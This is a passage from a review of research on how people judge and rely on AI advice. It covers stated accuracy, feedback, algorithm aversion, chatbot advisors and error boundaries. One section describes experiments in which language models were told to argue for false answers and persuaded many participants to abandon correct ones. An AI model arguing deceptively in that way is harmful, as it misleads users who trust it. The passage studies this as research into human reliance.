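| 3 | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80%, 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

The third experiment showed that observed accuracy strongly affected switching, whatever accuracy figure people had read. But it also seems to contradict the second experiment, where the stated figure made no detectable difference when the model had got only 55% right. In the third experiment, the stated figure made a clear difference at that same observed accuracy.

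Yin and colleagues reply that the stated figures were 30 points apart in experiment 2 and 40 points apart in experiment 3. With samples of this size, a test could detect the effect of stating 90% rather than 50% and still miss the effect of stating 90% rather than 60%. This explanation is reasonable. A bigger sample can't explain why only experiment 3 detected an effect, because its groups were no larger than those in experiment 2. It may also matter that random guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question, so stating that figure amounts to a warning that the model is useless. Either way, experiment 2 shows that the effect was small after the model performed poorly, not that it was zero.

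People seem more willing to discount a high stated accuracy after seeing a model do badly than a low one after seeing it do well. A model that is truly right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in 100,000, so people who saw that result had good reason to stop believing the 90% figure. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right only about four times in 100,000. People who saw a perfect score had just as much reason to discard the 60% figure, yet they still switched less than people who had read 90%. Yin and colleagues didn't test this difference directly, and couldn't have done so in experiment 2, because the 55% and 100% versions used different dates.

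### How people revised their reliance

Yin and colleagues then went back to the first two experiments and considered three rules that people might have followed when they saw the feedback screen:

- **Stated vs. observed:** rely on the model more if it scored better than its stated accuracy, and less otherwise.
- **Self vs. stated:** rely on it more if its stated accuracy is above one's own score, and less otherwise.
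- **Self vs. observed:** rely on it more if its observed accuracy is above one's own score, and less otherwise.

In experiment 1, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This counts against the idea that they were comparing the model's performance with its stated accuracy.

To separate the other two rules, Yin and colleagues picked out 176 people whose own score was above the stated 60% or 70% but below the observed 80%. These people should have relied on the model less if they compared their own score with the stated figure, and more if they compared it with the observed one. Their switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group. The rise was clear among the 146 people who had read 60%, but uncertain among the 30 who had read 70%. So the data favoured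 the rule that people compare their own score with the model's observed score.

The one exception was a group in experiment 2 who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves. They should have relied on it more, but their switch fraction hardly changed. When a model falls far short of its stated accuracy, people may not rely on it more even if it outperforms them.

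This analysis was exploratory, and it supported the winning rule mostly by ruling out the alternatives. Everyone saw the feedback screen, so there was no comparison group to show how much reliance would have risen over forty rounds without it. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in experiment 1 scored at least as well as the model, so there was almost no evidence on whether people who beat a model then rely on it less.

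### Explaining what 75% means

People might fail to act on an accuracy figure because they don't really understand it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. One group saw only the AI's advice, and another also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The third group read the figure with an analogy saying that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

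Neither the figure nor the analogies detectably changed reliance. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 70%. The average final score was 54% with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice scored 43%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The analogies worked better as explanations than as decision aids. People who knew the subject of their analogy well found the analogy more useful and said they understood the system better. But He and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the AI, so it is hard to know whether the analogies made the figure clearer. Many people may have already understood it. Of the 57 participants who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 said the percentage alone was enough.

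It is less clear why the analogies went with lower scores. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could be wrong, which made their own judgement look safer. However, none of the measures of reliance fell significantly. The final score also depends on the answers people gave before they saw the advice, so some of the gap may come from weaker first answers. A follow-up study, in which 248 people each saw all three analogies, found no difference in reliance between them, but it had no group without an analogy and so can't show whether using one helps or harms.

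This result seems to contradict Yin et al., who found that stated accuracy does affect reliance. He et al. point out that the effect appeared only at 90% and 95%, and that stating 60% or 70% had no more effect than giving no figure. A figure of 75% is much closer to 60% and 70% than to 90% and 95%. By their reading, even the highest figures raised agreement with the model only from about 75% to about 80%.

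Sample size probably matters as well. He and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an eta squared of about 0.06, which is roughly what Yin and colleagues found across their whole range, from no figure to 95%. A single figure of 75% should have a much smaller effect, which a study of this size could easily miss. A middling figure therefore probably has little effect, rather than none.

He and colleagues think the real obstacle was that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans. This fits the evidence that most people are overconfident, and it would explain why a clearer picture of the AI didn't help. But they didn't ask participants to rate their own performance, so this remains a guess.

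### Three labels for one algorithm

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested a high and a low accuracy figure on the same people. In their first experiment, 94 people, nearly all in Germany, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They did one block of 48 pairs without help and three blocks with advice. They believed the advice came from three different algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but it all came from one algorithm that was right about 93% of the time.

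Participants did better with the AI than without it when the label said 95% or "unknown". Compared with working alone, the odds of a correct decision were 34% higher with the 95% label and 36% higher with the "unknown" label. With the 70% label, the improvement was smaller and not quite statistically significant. None of the differences between the three labels was significant, although Kokje and colleagues emphasize that people improved most when they had no accuracy figure.

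Compared with the 95% label, the 70% label lowered the odds of a correct decision by about 17% when the AI was right and raised them by about 44% when it was wrong. This fits the idea that a low figure makes people more sceptical of all advice without helping them pick out the errors. The evidence is thin because the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither comparison was significant on its own.

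Scepticism about an AI this accurate does more harm than good, because much more of its advice is right than wrong. A label that understates a poor AI's accuracy could instead protect people from following wrong advice.

Kokje and colleagues also describe a 2023 face-matching experiment by Carragher and Hancock, who used two AIs that actually differed in accuracy. Participants who didn't know the two accuracy rates performed about as well as those who did. Both experiments suggest that an overall accuracy figure adds little when people can look at the faces and judge the advice for themselves.

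### A figure needs something to compare it with

People can easily place an accuracy percentage between guessing and perfection, but other measures of performance are harder to interpret. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast stock prices from a one-year price chart. Half of them read that the algorithm advising them had an average error of 4.9%, and the other half read 18.4%. The error is the average distance between the forecast and the real price, as a percentage of the real price.

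Some students went straight to the main task. Others first practised on ten charts and then saw their own average error, which was about 8%. A third group also saw the algorithm's error on the same charts. The table gives the average weight of advice when students could revise their forecasts freely.

| What students knew | Algorithm with 4.9% error | Algorithm with 18.4% error |
|---|---|---|
| The stated error | 0.52 | 0.47 |
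| The stated error and their own practice score | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The stated error and both practice scores | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway towards the algorithm's, whether its stated error was 4.9% or 18.4%. They had no way of knowing whether 18.4% was good or bad for this kind of task. Once they had seen their own score, the stated figure made a large difference. This result also answers a question that Yin and colleagues left open, by showing that people rely on an algorithm much less after finding out that they can beat it.

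When students had to choose one forecast or the other, the stated figure had some effect even without practice. They chose the better algorithm's forecast 62% of the time and the worse one's 48% of the time. After practice, the shares were 48% and 20%.

Practice therefore reduced reliance on the good algorithm too, even though it showed students that the algorithm was better than they were. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect. A simpler explanation is that practice may have shown students they were not as bad at the task as they had feared, since those who had practised rated their own forecasts more favourably. The drop in reliance was clear only when students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's.

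The students also gave some weight to the bad algorithm's forecasts, which made their own forecasts less accurate. Among students who had practised and then had to choose, the average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8% after they saw the algorithm's forecasts. Without practice, it rose from 8.2% to 10.3%. Giving some weight to a worse forecast can be sensible in other cases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

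People can also compare accuracy figures when they see those of several systems side by side. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave 330 people thirty decisions about skin cancer, loans and hotel reviews. For each decision, people could answer themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AIs. The good AIs were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each AI, while others saw only its name.

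The labels helped people avoid bad AIs. When three of the ten AIs were bad, people who saw labels earned about 36 more coins on each set of ten decisions, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers. With six bad AIs, they gained about 0.8 of an answer, and with nine there was no reliable gain. The labels affected which AI people chose but had no detectable effect on how often they delegated.

Another group of 30 people had enough information to identify the one good AI in the pool. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to an AI, although earlier studies suggested they would be right in only 50% to 60% of such cases alone. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this, but we can't tell from the experiment which of them did. The result does show that people can believe an accuracy figure, use it to choose well among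 AIs, and still prefer their own judgement.

### Why an honest test figure can mislead

Taking stated accuracy more seriously may help people, but only if the figure applies to their own cases, and even an honest figure may not.

The accuracy figures in the speed-dating experiments were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 *held-out* cases, which were not used in training. On the forty dates that participants saw, all four models made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time. The 95% figure was therefore accurate for the held-out cases but higher than the model's accuracy in the experiment.

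The researchers had selected those dates, but differences of this kind also arise in ordinary use. Computer scientists call it *distribution shift* when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explains that accuracy often drops as a result. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed that publicly available health models failed on kinds of data that weren't in their training sets. A test on held-out cases usually won't reveal the problem, because these cases tend to come from the same source as the training data.

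The figure can also be wrong in the other direction. In the stock-price experiment, the bad algorithm's error was 18.4% on a large test set but 10.1% on the ten practice charts. The good algorithm's was 4.9% on the test set and 5.9% on the charts. Tse and colleagues attribute these gaps to the small number of charts.

Small samples make it hard to check a stated accuracy figure against experience. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 cases right, so a user could easily conclude that an accurate figure was false.

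An AI's overall accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, even if its accuracy on each kind stays the same. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and four fifths of the test cases were easy. Its stated accuracy is then 90%, but in a clinic that sees equal numbers of both, it will be right 82.5% of the time. A doctor who is right on 80% of the hard cases would do best to ignore the AI on those. But from the 90% figure, the doctor could conclude that the AI is the better judge on every kind of case.

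The face-matching algorithm shows how an average can hide variation. Kokje and colleagues ran it on 100 pairs of Arab faces and 100 pairs of white faces from a Glasgow database. It made 11 errors on the Arab pairs and three on the white pairs, so its overall accuracy of 93% was an average of about 89% and 97%. For someone checking passports at an airport in the Gulf, the relevant figure would be 89%.

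An average accuracy figure can also hide the kind of error that matters most. At a border, nearly all travellers are who they say they are. If 5% were impostors, a system that answered "match" every time would be 95% accurate and catch none of them.

People have to judge how likely an AI's good test score is to carry over to their own cases. Erlei and colleagues built this problem into their experiment. A third of the bad AIs had a high accuracy label because they did well in tests, but they failed on the participants' cases. How reliable a high accuracy label was therefore depended on the share of bad AIs in the pool.

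| Bad AIs in the pool | AIs with a label of about 90% | Good AIs among them | Average accuracy of the labelled AIs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

An AI with the same label was therefore much better than most participants in the first pool and much worse in the last. People adjusted far too little to this difference. They delegated too rarely when bad systems were scarce and too often when they were common, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. An AI that gets only 15% of yes-or-no questions right is an extreme case, and real systems that generalize badly will mostly do better than that. But real users also have less information, since they rarely get a result after every decision.

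Users may not become more careful when an AI handles cases unlike its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on an AI more in such cases, even though it did worse on them. This could happen because these cases may also be unfamiliar to the users, who then feel less able to disagree with the AI.

How well a person and an AI complement each other on one subject is not a reliable guide to how well they will on another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* fitted a formula for combining human and AI estimates on some topics, then applied it to a topic it had left out. On some topics the formula did as well as or better than one fitted to that topic, but the results varied widely and were hard to predict.

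### Language models

These problems are worse for a chatbot, which answers questions about tax, medicine and cooking. A single percentage would average over tasks that differ far more than two sets of faces. This may be one reason why experiments with language models have mostly studied other cues. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions in which accuracy information could increase reliance, but the work it cites on language models deals mostly with explanations and expressions of uncertainty.

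Some of these experiments deliberately don't tell participants how accurate the AI is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered eight questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The researchers didn't tell them how often the AI was right or which answers were correct. Most people who use a chatbot have similarly little information about its accuracy.

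Experience alone doesn't seem to substitute for a stated accuracy figure. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to assistants with good, mixed or bad track records and never found out whether the advice had been right. An assistant's persuasiveness didn't depend on its record, and people's reliance didn't change systematically over repeated conversations. In an otherwise identical experiment with feedback, people came to rely on the good and bad assistants to different degrees.

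## How people learn accuracy from watching the system

People who have no accuracy figure for an AI could work out how good it is by watching it. In the speed-dating experiments of Yin and colleagues, a model's observed score strongly affected how much participants relied on it, but they saw that score on a screen after twenty cases. Outside the laboratory, users have to collect the results themselves. This works only if the results arrive while the user still remembers the advice and depend mainly on whether the advice was right.

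A forecast of rain meets all these conditions by the evening. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives examples of advice that doesn't. Financial, dietary and career advice may take a long time to prove right or wrong. A job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the AI that helped write it. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a clear answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to spot an error when they read it.

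A user's own decision can keep them from learning whether the AI was right. A bank that refuses a loan on an AI's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, had 360 people judge whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. On each of the last twenty mushrooms, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to an AI without seeing its answer, and they learned at once whether the decision was right. The AI was right on 16 of the 20, but people who answered for themselves did not find out what it would have said, so those who delegated least had the least chance to learn how accurate it was.

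Even users who see every result immediately need many cases to tell whether an AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose again that the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. After 20 cases, there is nearly a three in ten chance that the AI has done no better than the user. After 100 cases, the chance is still about 6%. People who form a firm view of an AI within a few days are therefore probably relying on something besides how often it has been right.

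### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Early research on this question used statistical forecasting models, which were much simpler than today's AI. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether an algorithm's or a human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

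Losing some confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make an error is reasonable, especially for someone who expected no errors. But abandoning it for a forecaster who makes more errors is a mistake.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. People moved their estimates further towards numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

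The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply when they see errors. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how people responded to advice before they had seen any results, while the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared after people had seen results. Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), also says that the aversion is especially pronounced once people have seen an algorithm err.

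Timing is probably only part of the explanation. The same follow-up cites experiments in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to an algorithm's, so it also matters whether the human alternative is an expert or a stranger. The form of the decision may matter too, as it seemed to in Tse and colleagues' stock-price experiment. The 2015 participants had to pick one forecaster, whereas Logg's could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice.

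### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

People might react differently to an AI's record than to a human's because the records differ. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, ruled this out by showing everyone identical records. They recruited 900 people online and analysed 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 histories of eight successes or failures, and after each one decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

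One group read that the histories were an AI model's predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall. Another read that they were a person's predictions, and a third that they were dice rolls, where a success meant beating a fixed, unknown number. Half the histories contained five or six successes, and the other half contained two or three.

After a mostly successful history, people were more likely to count on another success, by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. A simple comparison found no significant difference between the AI and human groups, but a regression that used every decision found one. People therefore learned from the AI's record about as readily as from the human's, or perhaps slightly less.

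People may have learned too much from both records. One-day movements in share prices are close to unpredictable, so six correct predictions out of eight are mostly luck. The dice record is much more informative because the number to beat stays the same throughout. If that number is equally likely to be anything from one to six, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of another success, and two in eight imply about 30%. Herold and colleagues deliberately didn't assess whether people's inferences were correct, but people seem to have reacted more strongly to the share-price record than to the dice record, even though it was less informative.

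Participants then chose whether a human or an AI would supply one last history for them to judge. The table combines participants who heard that they did well in the earlier rounds with those who heard that they did badly.

| Source of the earlier histories | Chose the AI for the last round |
|---|---|
| Dice | 82% |
| Human | 82% |
| AI | 57% |

People who had seen neither an AI's nor a human's record mostly preferred the AI. Seeing a human's mixed record left that preference unchanged, but seeing the same record from an AI reduced it by 25 points. This resembles the 2015 result, although Herold and colleagues don't present it that way. People may have expected little from a human stock-picker and a lot from an AI, so being right half the time disappointed them only when it came from the AI. Some may also have just wanted a change. The evidence is indirect, because participants chose whose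 success to guess at, not whose advice to follow.

### Five conversations with an AI advisor

The older experiments used numbers or yes-or-no predictions. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which could either reveal its mistakes or cover them up. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested this in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window. In the first two experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.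 In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the share of participants it persuaded in that conversation is a switch fraction.

| Experiment and advisor | Did people learn the correct answers? | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
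| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. They relied less on an advisor that had been wrong four times than on one that had been right four times. The advisor that was right half the time fell in between, but its persuasion rate did not differ significantly from either. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students who never saw the correct answers, and the advisor's record made no difference.

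The rates in these two experiments are high partly because the last question was the one each student felt least sure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have changed such an answer by chance, so that is the baseline for the 61% who followed a consistently wrong advisor.

In Experiment 3, unlike in the comparison between the first two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not. The last question was now one that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The paper's headline figures come from the students who saw the correct answers. Of those whose advisor had a perfect record, 67% were persuaded to give up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose advisor had always been wrong.

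Students who were not shown the correct answers gave up the right answer 38% of the time with the previously reliable advisor and 48% of the time with the unreliable one. This shows that they had failed to recognize the bad advisor, but it doesn't show that people prefer one, because the difference was not statistically significant.

Other students in experiment 3 just read a message stating which answer was correct, without any conversation. When they had seen the results of the AI's earlier answers, the message persuaded 25% of them if those answers had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. An AI that had been wrong four times but could argue its case was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times and only stated its answer. Conversation mainly made people more likely to agree, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it made them more sensitive to the AI's record.

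### Why reliance starts high

In Experiment 4, the participants were American adults recruited online, the AI was the newer model GPT-5, and everyone could see the correct answers. Some participants talked to the AI, and others talked to another participant who was told to argue for an assigned answer. Overall, people ended up with the advisor's answer after 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. The paper's abstract describes this as greater trust in AI advisors, but the figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the answer the person already had.

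The gap is also weak evidence that people prefer AI itself. Participants weren't told whether their advisor was an AI or a person, and those with a human advisor were about equally likely to guess either. Their guess had no detectable effect on whether they followed the advice. The AI's messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics, so better arguments could explain most of its advantage.

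A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors with the same records, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI's past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour. They also point out that many human advisors couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly.

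In the first conversation, before the AI had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". Their follow-up analysis partly qualifies that conclusion. When they compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for a true or a false answer, persuasion rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record.

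A simple model shows why errors can matter more than successes even for someone who learns sensibly. Suppose that a person's earlier use of chatbots has left them as confident as if they had seen 20 answers, 17 of them right. Adding new results to that count gives

estimated accuracy = (17 + right answers seen) / (20 + all answers seen)

The estimate starts at 85%. Four right answers raise it to 21/24, or 87.5%, while four wrong ones lower it to 17/24, or about 71%. This person weighs each result equally, but an estimate that starts near the top can fall further than it can rise. At 71%, it would still be sensible to follow the advisor on a question where they would otherwise be almost guessing. This may explain some of the 61% in experiment 1, but it doesn't explain why so many students in experiment 3 abandoned answers they felt 95% sure of.

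These persuasion rates probably don't carry over to ordinary use. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at a single American university, nobody in any of the four experiments was paid for correct answers, and the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. Real assistants aren't usually instructed to defend a false answer, and people may use them for years rather than for five short conversations. The comparison between people who saw the results and people who didn't is more solid, because the randomized version confirmed it.

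### Agreement as a substitute for results

When people can't see whether an AI's advice turned out to be right, they have to judge it by other signs, most obviously whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin studied this in three randomized experiments for *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021). When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned how well the model had done overall, and it also depended on how confident they felt in the cases where they and the model disagreed.

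Agreement does carry some information about accuracy. With two options and independent errors, and with p and q again standing for the AI's and the person's accuracy, the two agree in this share of cases:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| The person's accuracy (q) | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
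| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 77% |

Someone who is only guessing learns nothing about an AI's accuracy from whether it agrees with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a good AI only eight percentage points more often than with a poor one, which is hard to notice in everyday use. Agreement is much more informative when the person is right 95% of the time, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases where one feels sure.

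However, people's confidence is often misplaced. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A perfect AI would agree with those answers 55% of the time, and one that was always wrong would agree 45% of the time. The researchers chose hard questions, so this is an extreme case. But the same problem arises wherever people hold a common misconception, because an AI that shares it will look more reliable to them than one that corrects it.

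People who treat their own answers as the standard will also underrate an AI that is more accurate than they are. A person who is right 70% of the time would judge a perfect AI wrong in 30% of cases. In the running example, the AI's accuracy would appear to be 62% instead of 80%.

Agreement may also explain why earlier researchers found that people could judge advisors without seeing results, while Jones and colleagues did not. They cite a 2021 experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. Trusting such advisors helps if the shared answers tend to be correct. Jones and colleagues designed Experiment 2 so that agreement did not show whether the advisor was reliable. In the first four conversations, participants had been wrong on half of the questions, and both reliable and unreliable advisors agreed with them on half. The experiment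 is therefore better evidence about what people learn from an AI's arguments alone than about everything they could learn without seeing results.

Numerical advice can also show how much an advisor knows. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues also discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an advisor's estimate and range. An advisor who dated the American constitution to 1450 was obviously ignorant, and one who gave a range of nine centuries was obviously unsure. An answer of "A" or "B" reveals much less about the advisor's knowledge, and a fluent argument can make a bad answer look plausible.

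The students in Jones's experiments noticed some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when students who saw no results disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting false arguments didn't make them warier of the unreliable advisor in the last conversation. In experiment 2, students said the unreliable advisor had been wrong more often than the reliable one (average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

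### Early and late errors

An AI's score is the same whether its errors come early or late. If its accuracy is constant, an early mistake is as informative as a late one, but if the system might be changing, recent results should count more.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether people respond to the timing of a classifier's mistake. They asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched a classifier judge 14 images. In most versions, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, while a comparison group saw no mistake. The mistake was mild or severe and came at the start, at the end or at a random point.

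Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, and was 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Some of those who saw the mistake first said the correct answers afterwards had persuaded them to trust the AI.

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most, but their evidence is stronger for severity than for timing. Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Timing had a clear effect overall, but part of this came from people who saw no mistake. Without them, the effect of timing was only just significant, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. Differences between individual versions were significant only in the military setting, and none of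 the reported comparisons is between a severe mistake at the start and a severe one at the end. Each of the 16 versions had only about 23 people.

Earlier research with robots was also divided. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning. Both results could be right. An early error may shape a first impression, or later successes may make up for it. Which happens could depend on how long people use the system and how serious the error is.

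In Herold's experiment, some records were exact reversals of others. People were about as likely to count on an AI's next prediction whether its successes had come early or late. With dice, they were less likely to expect another success after recent ones, as if the luck were about to run out. Herold's participants saw all eight results together, while Freel's saw each image in turn and rated their trust right after the last one. A late error may therefore have a large effect mainly because it is fresh in people's memory, in which case some of the effect should fade. Freel and colleagues measured trust only once and didn't measure reliance, so their experiment can't settle this.

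### Correcting the system

Many AI products ask users to mark or correct mistakes. This gives users a reason to look closely at the output but may also distort their impression of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system feedback thought it less accurate than people who didn't, whether its actual accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

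The same research group later ran three experiments on the question, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They kept the system's accuracy at exactly 80% throughout. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Half of each group believed that the system was learning from their answers, although it never changed.

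According to the paper's abstract, correcting the boxes lowered both perceived accuracy and trust, but in the detailed results, the difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance and the difference in trust was not significant. People who corrected the boxes did rate the system's change over time more negatively. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. Half of the experimental groups came from the 2020 study, so the paper doesn't independently confirm that study.

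A clearer result is that people's estimates of accuracy fell between the first and last rounds, whichever kind of feedback they gave. Participants could see whether a face was in the box, and the researchers excluded anyone who often missed the system's errors. So estimates can fall even when people can check every answer and the true accuracy stays the same.

In the other two experiments, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy rose. The system now sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace those words with their own. Among 144 online workers, the estimates rose in every round. They also rose between the first and last rounds among 94 students who saw the rounds in varying orders, so the order of the passages can't explain the increase.

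Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of feedback. Fixing a misplaced box means correcting an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words lets people bring the system closer to their own way of thinking. But perceived accuracy also rose among people who gave the text system no feedback, so choosing the words can't be the main cause. The two tasks also differed in length, material and how obvious the errors looked. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. This explanation fits the results better, because everyone in the text experiments saw the highlighted words, and the students rated those words as more relevant by the last round.

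## How people judge which cases an AI will get right

A user who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time still has to work out which answers to reject. This is much easier if the AI's errors follow a pattern. Suppose the AI is right on all of 75 ordinary cases but only five of 25 unusual ones, while the user is right 70% of the time on both kinds. A user who always follows the AI will be right 80% of the time, but one who recognizes the unusual cases and relies on their own judgment for those will be right 92.5% of the time.

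An AI's *error boundary* separates the kinds of case it gets right from the kinds it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defined it as a function that takes a case and the AI's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if not. In lending, an AI's decision boundary separates applicants it would approve from those it would refuse, while its error boundary separates applicants it judges correctly from those it misjudges.

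Users form their own idea of which cases the AI gets right, but they can base it only on the information they see. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking their medication when the AI's records don't show this, and the AI may have recent test results that the doctor hasn't looked at. Errors that follow a clear pattern in the AI's data can therefore look random to the doctor.

### Learning the boundary by trial and error

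Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for computing. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

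Most players got better with practice, though progress could be uneven. One player's AI, called Marvin, was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. The player later learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle, and only after that consistently overrode Marvin on all small circles. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds, although the rule involved just two features.

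Players generally scored lower when the rule for Marvin's errors was more complicated. They scored higher when Marvin was wrong about one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it was wrong about two unrelated kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of visible features, though, they scored higher when the rule had more conditions and was therefore more specific.

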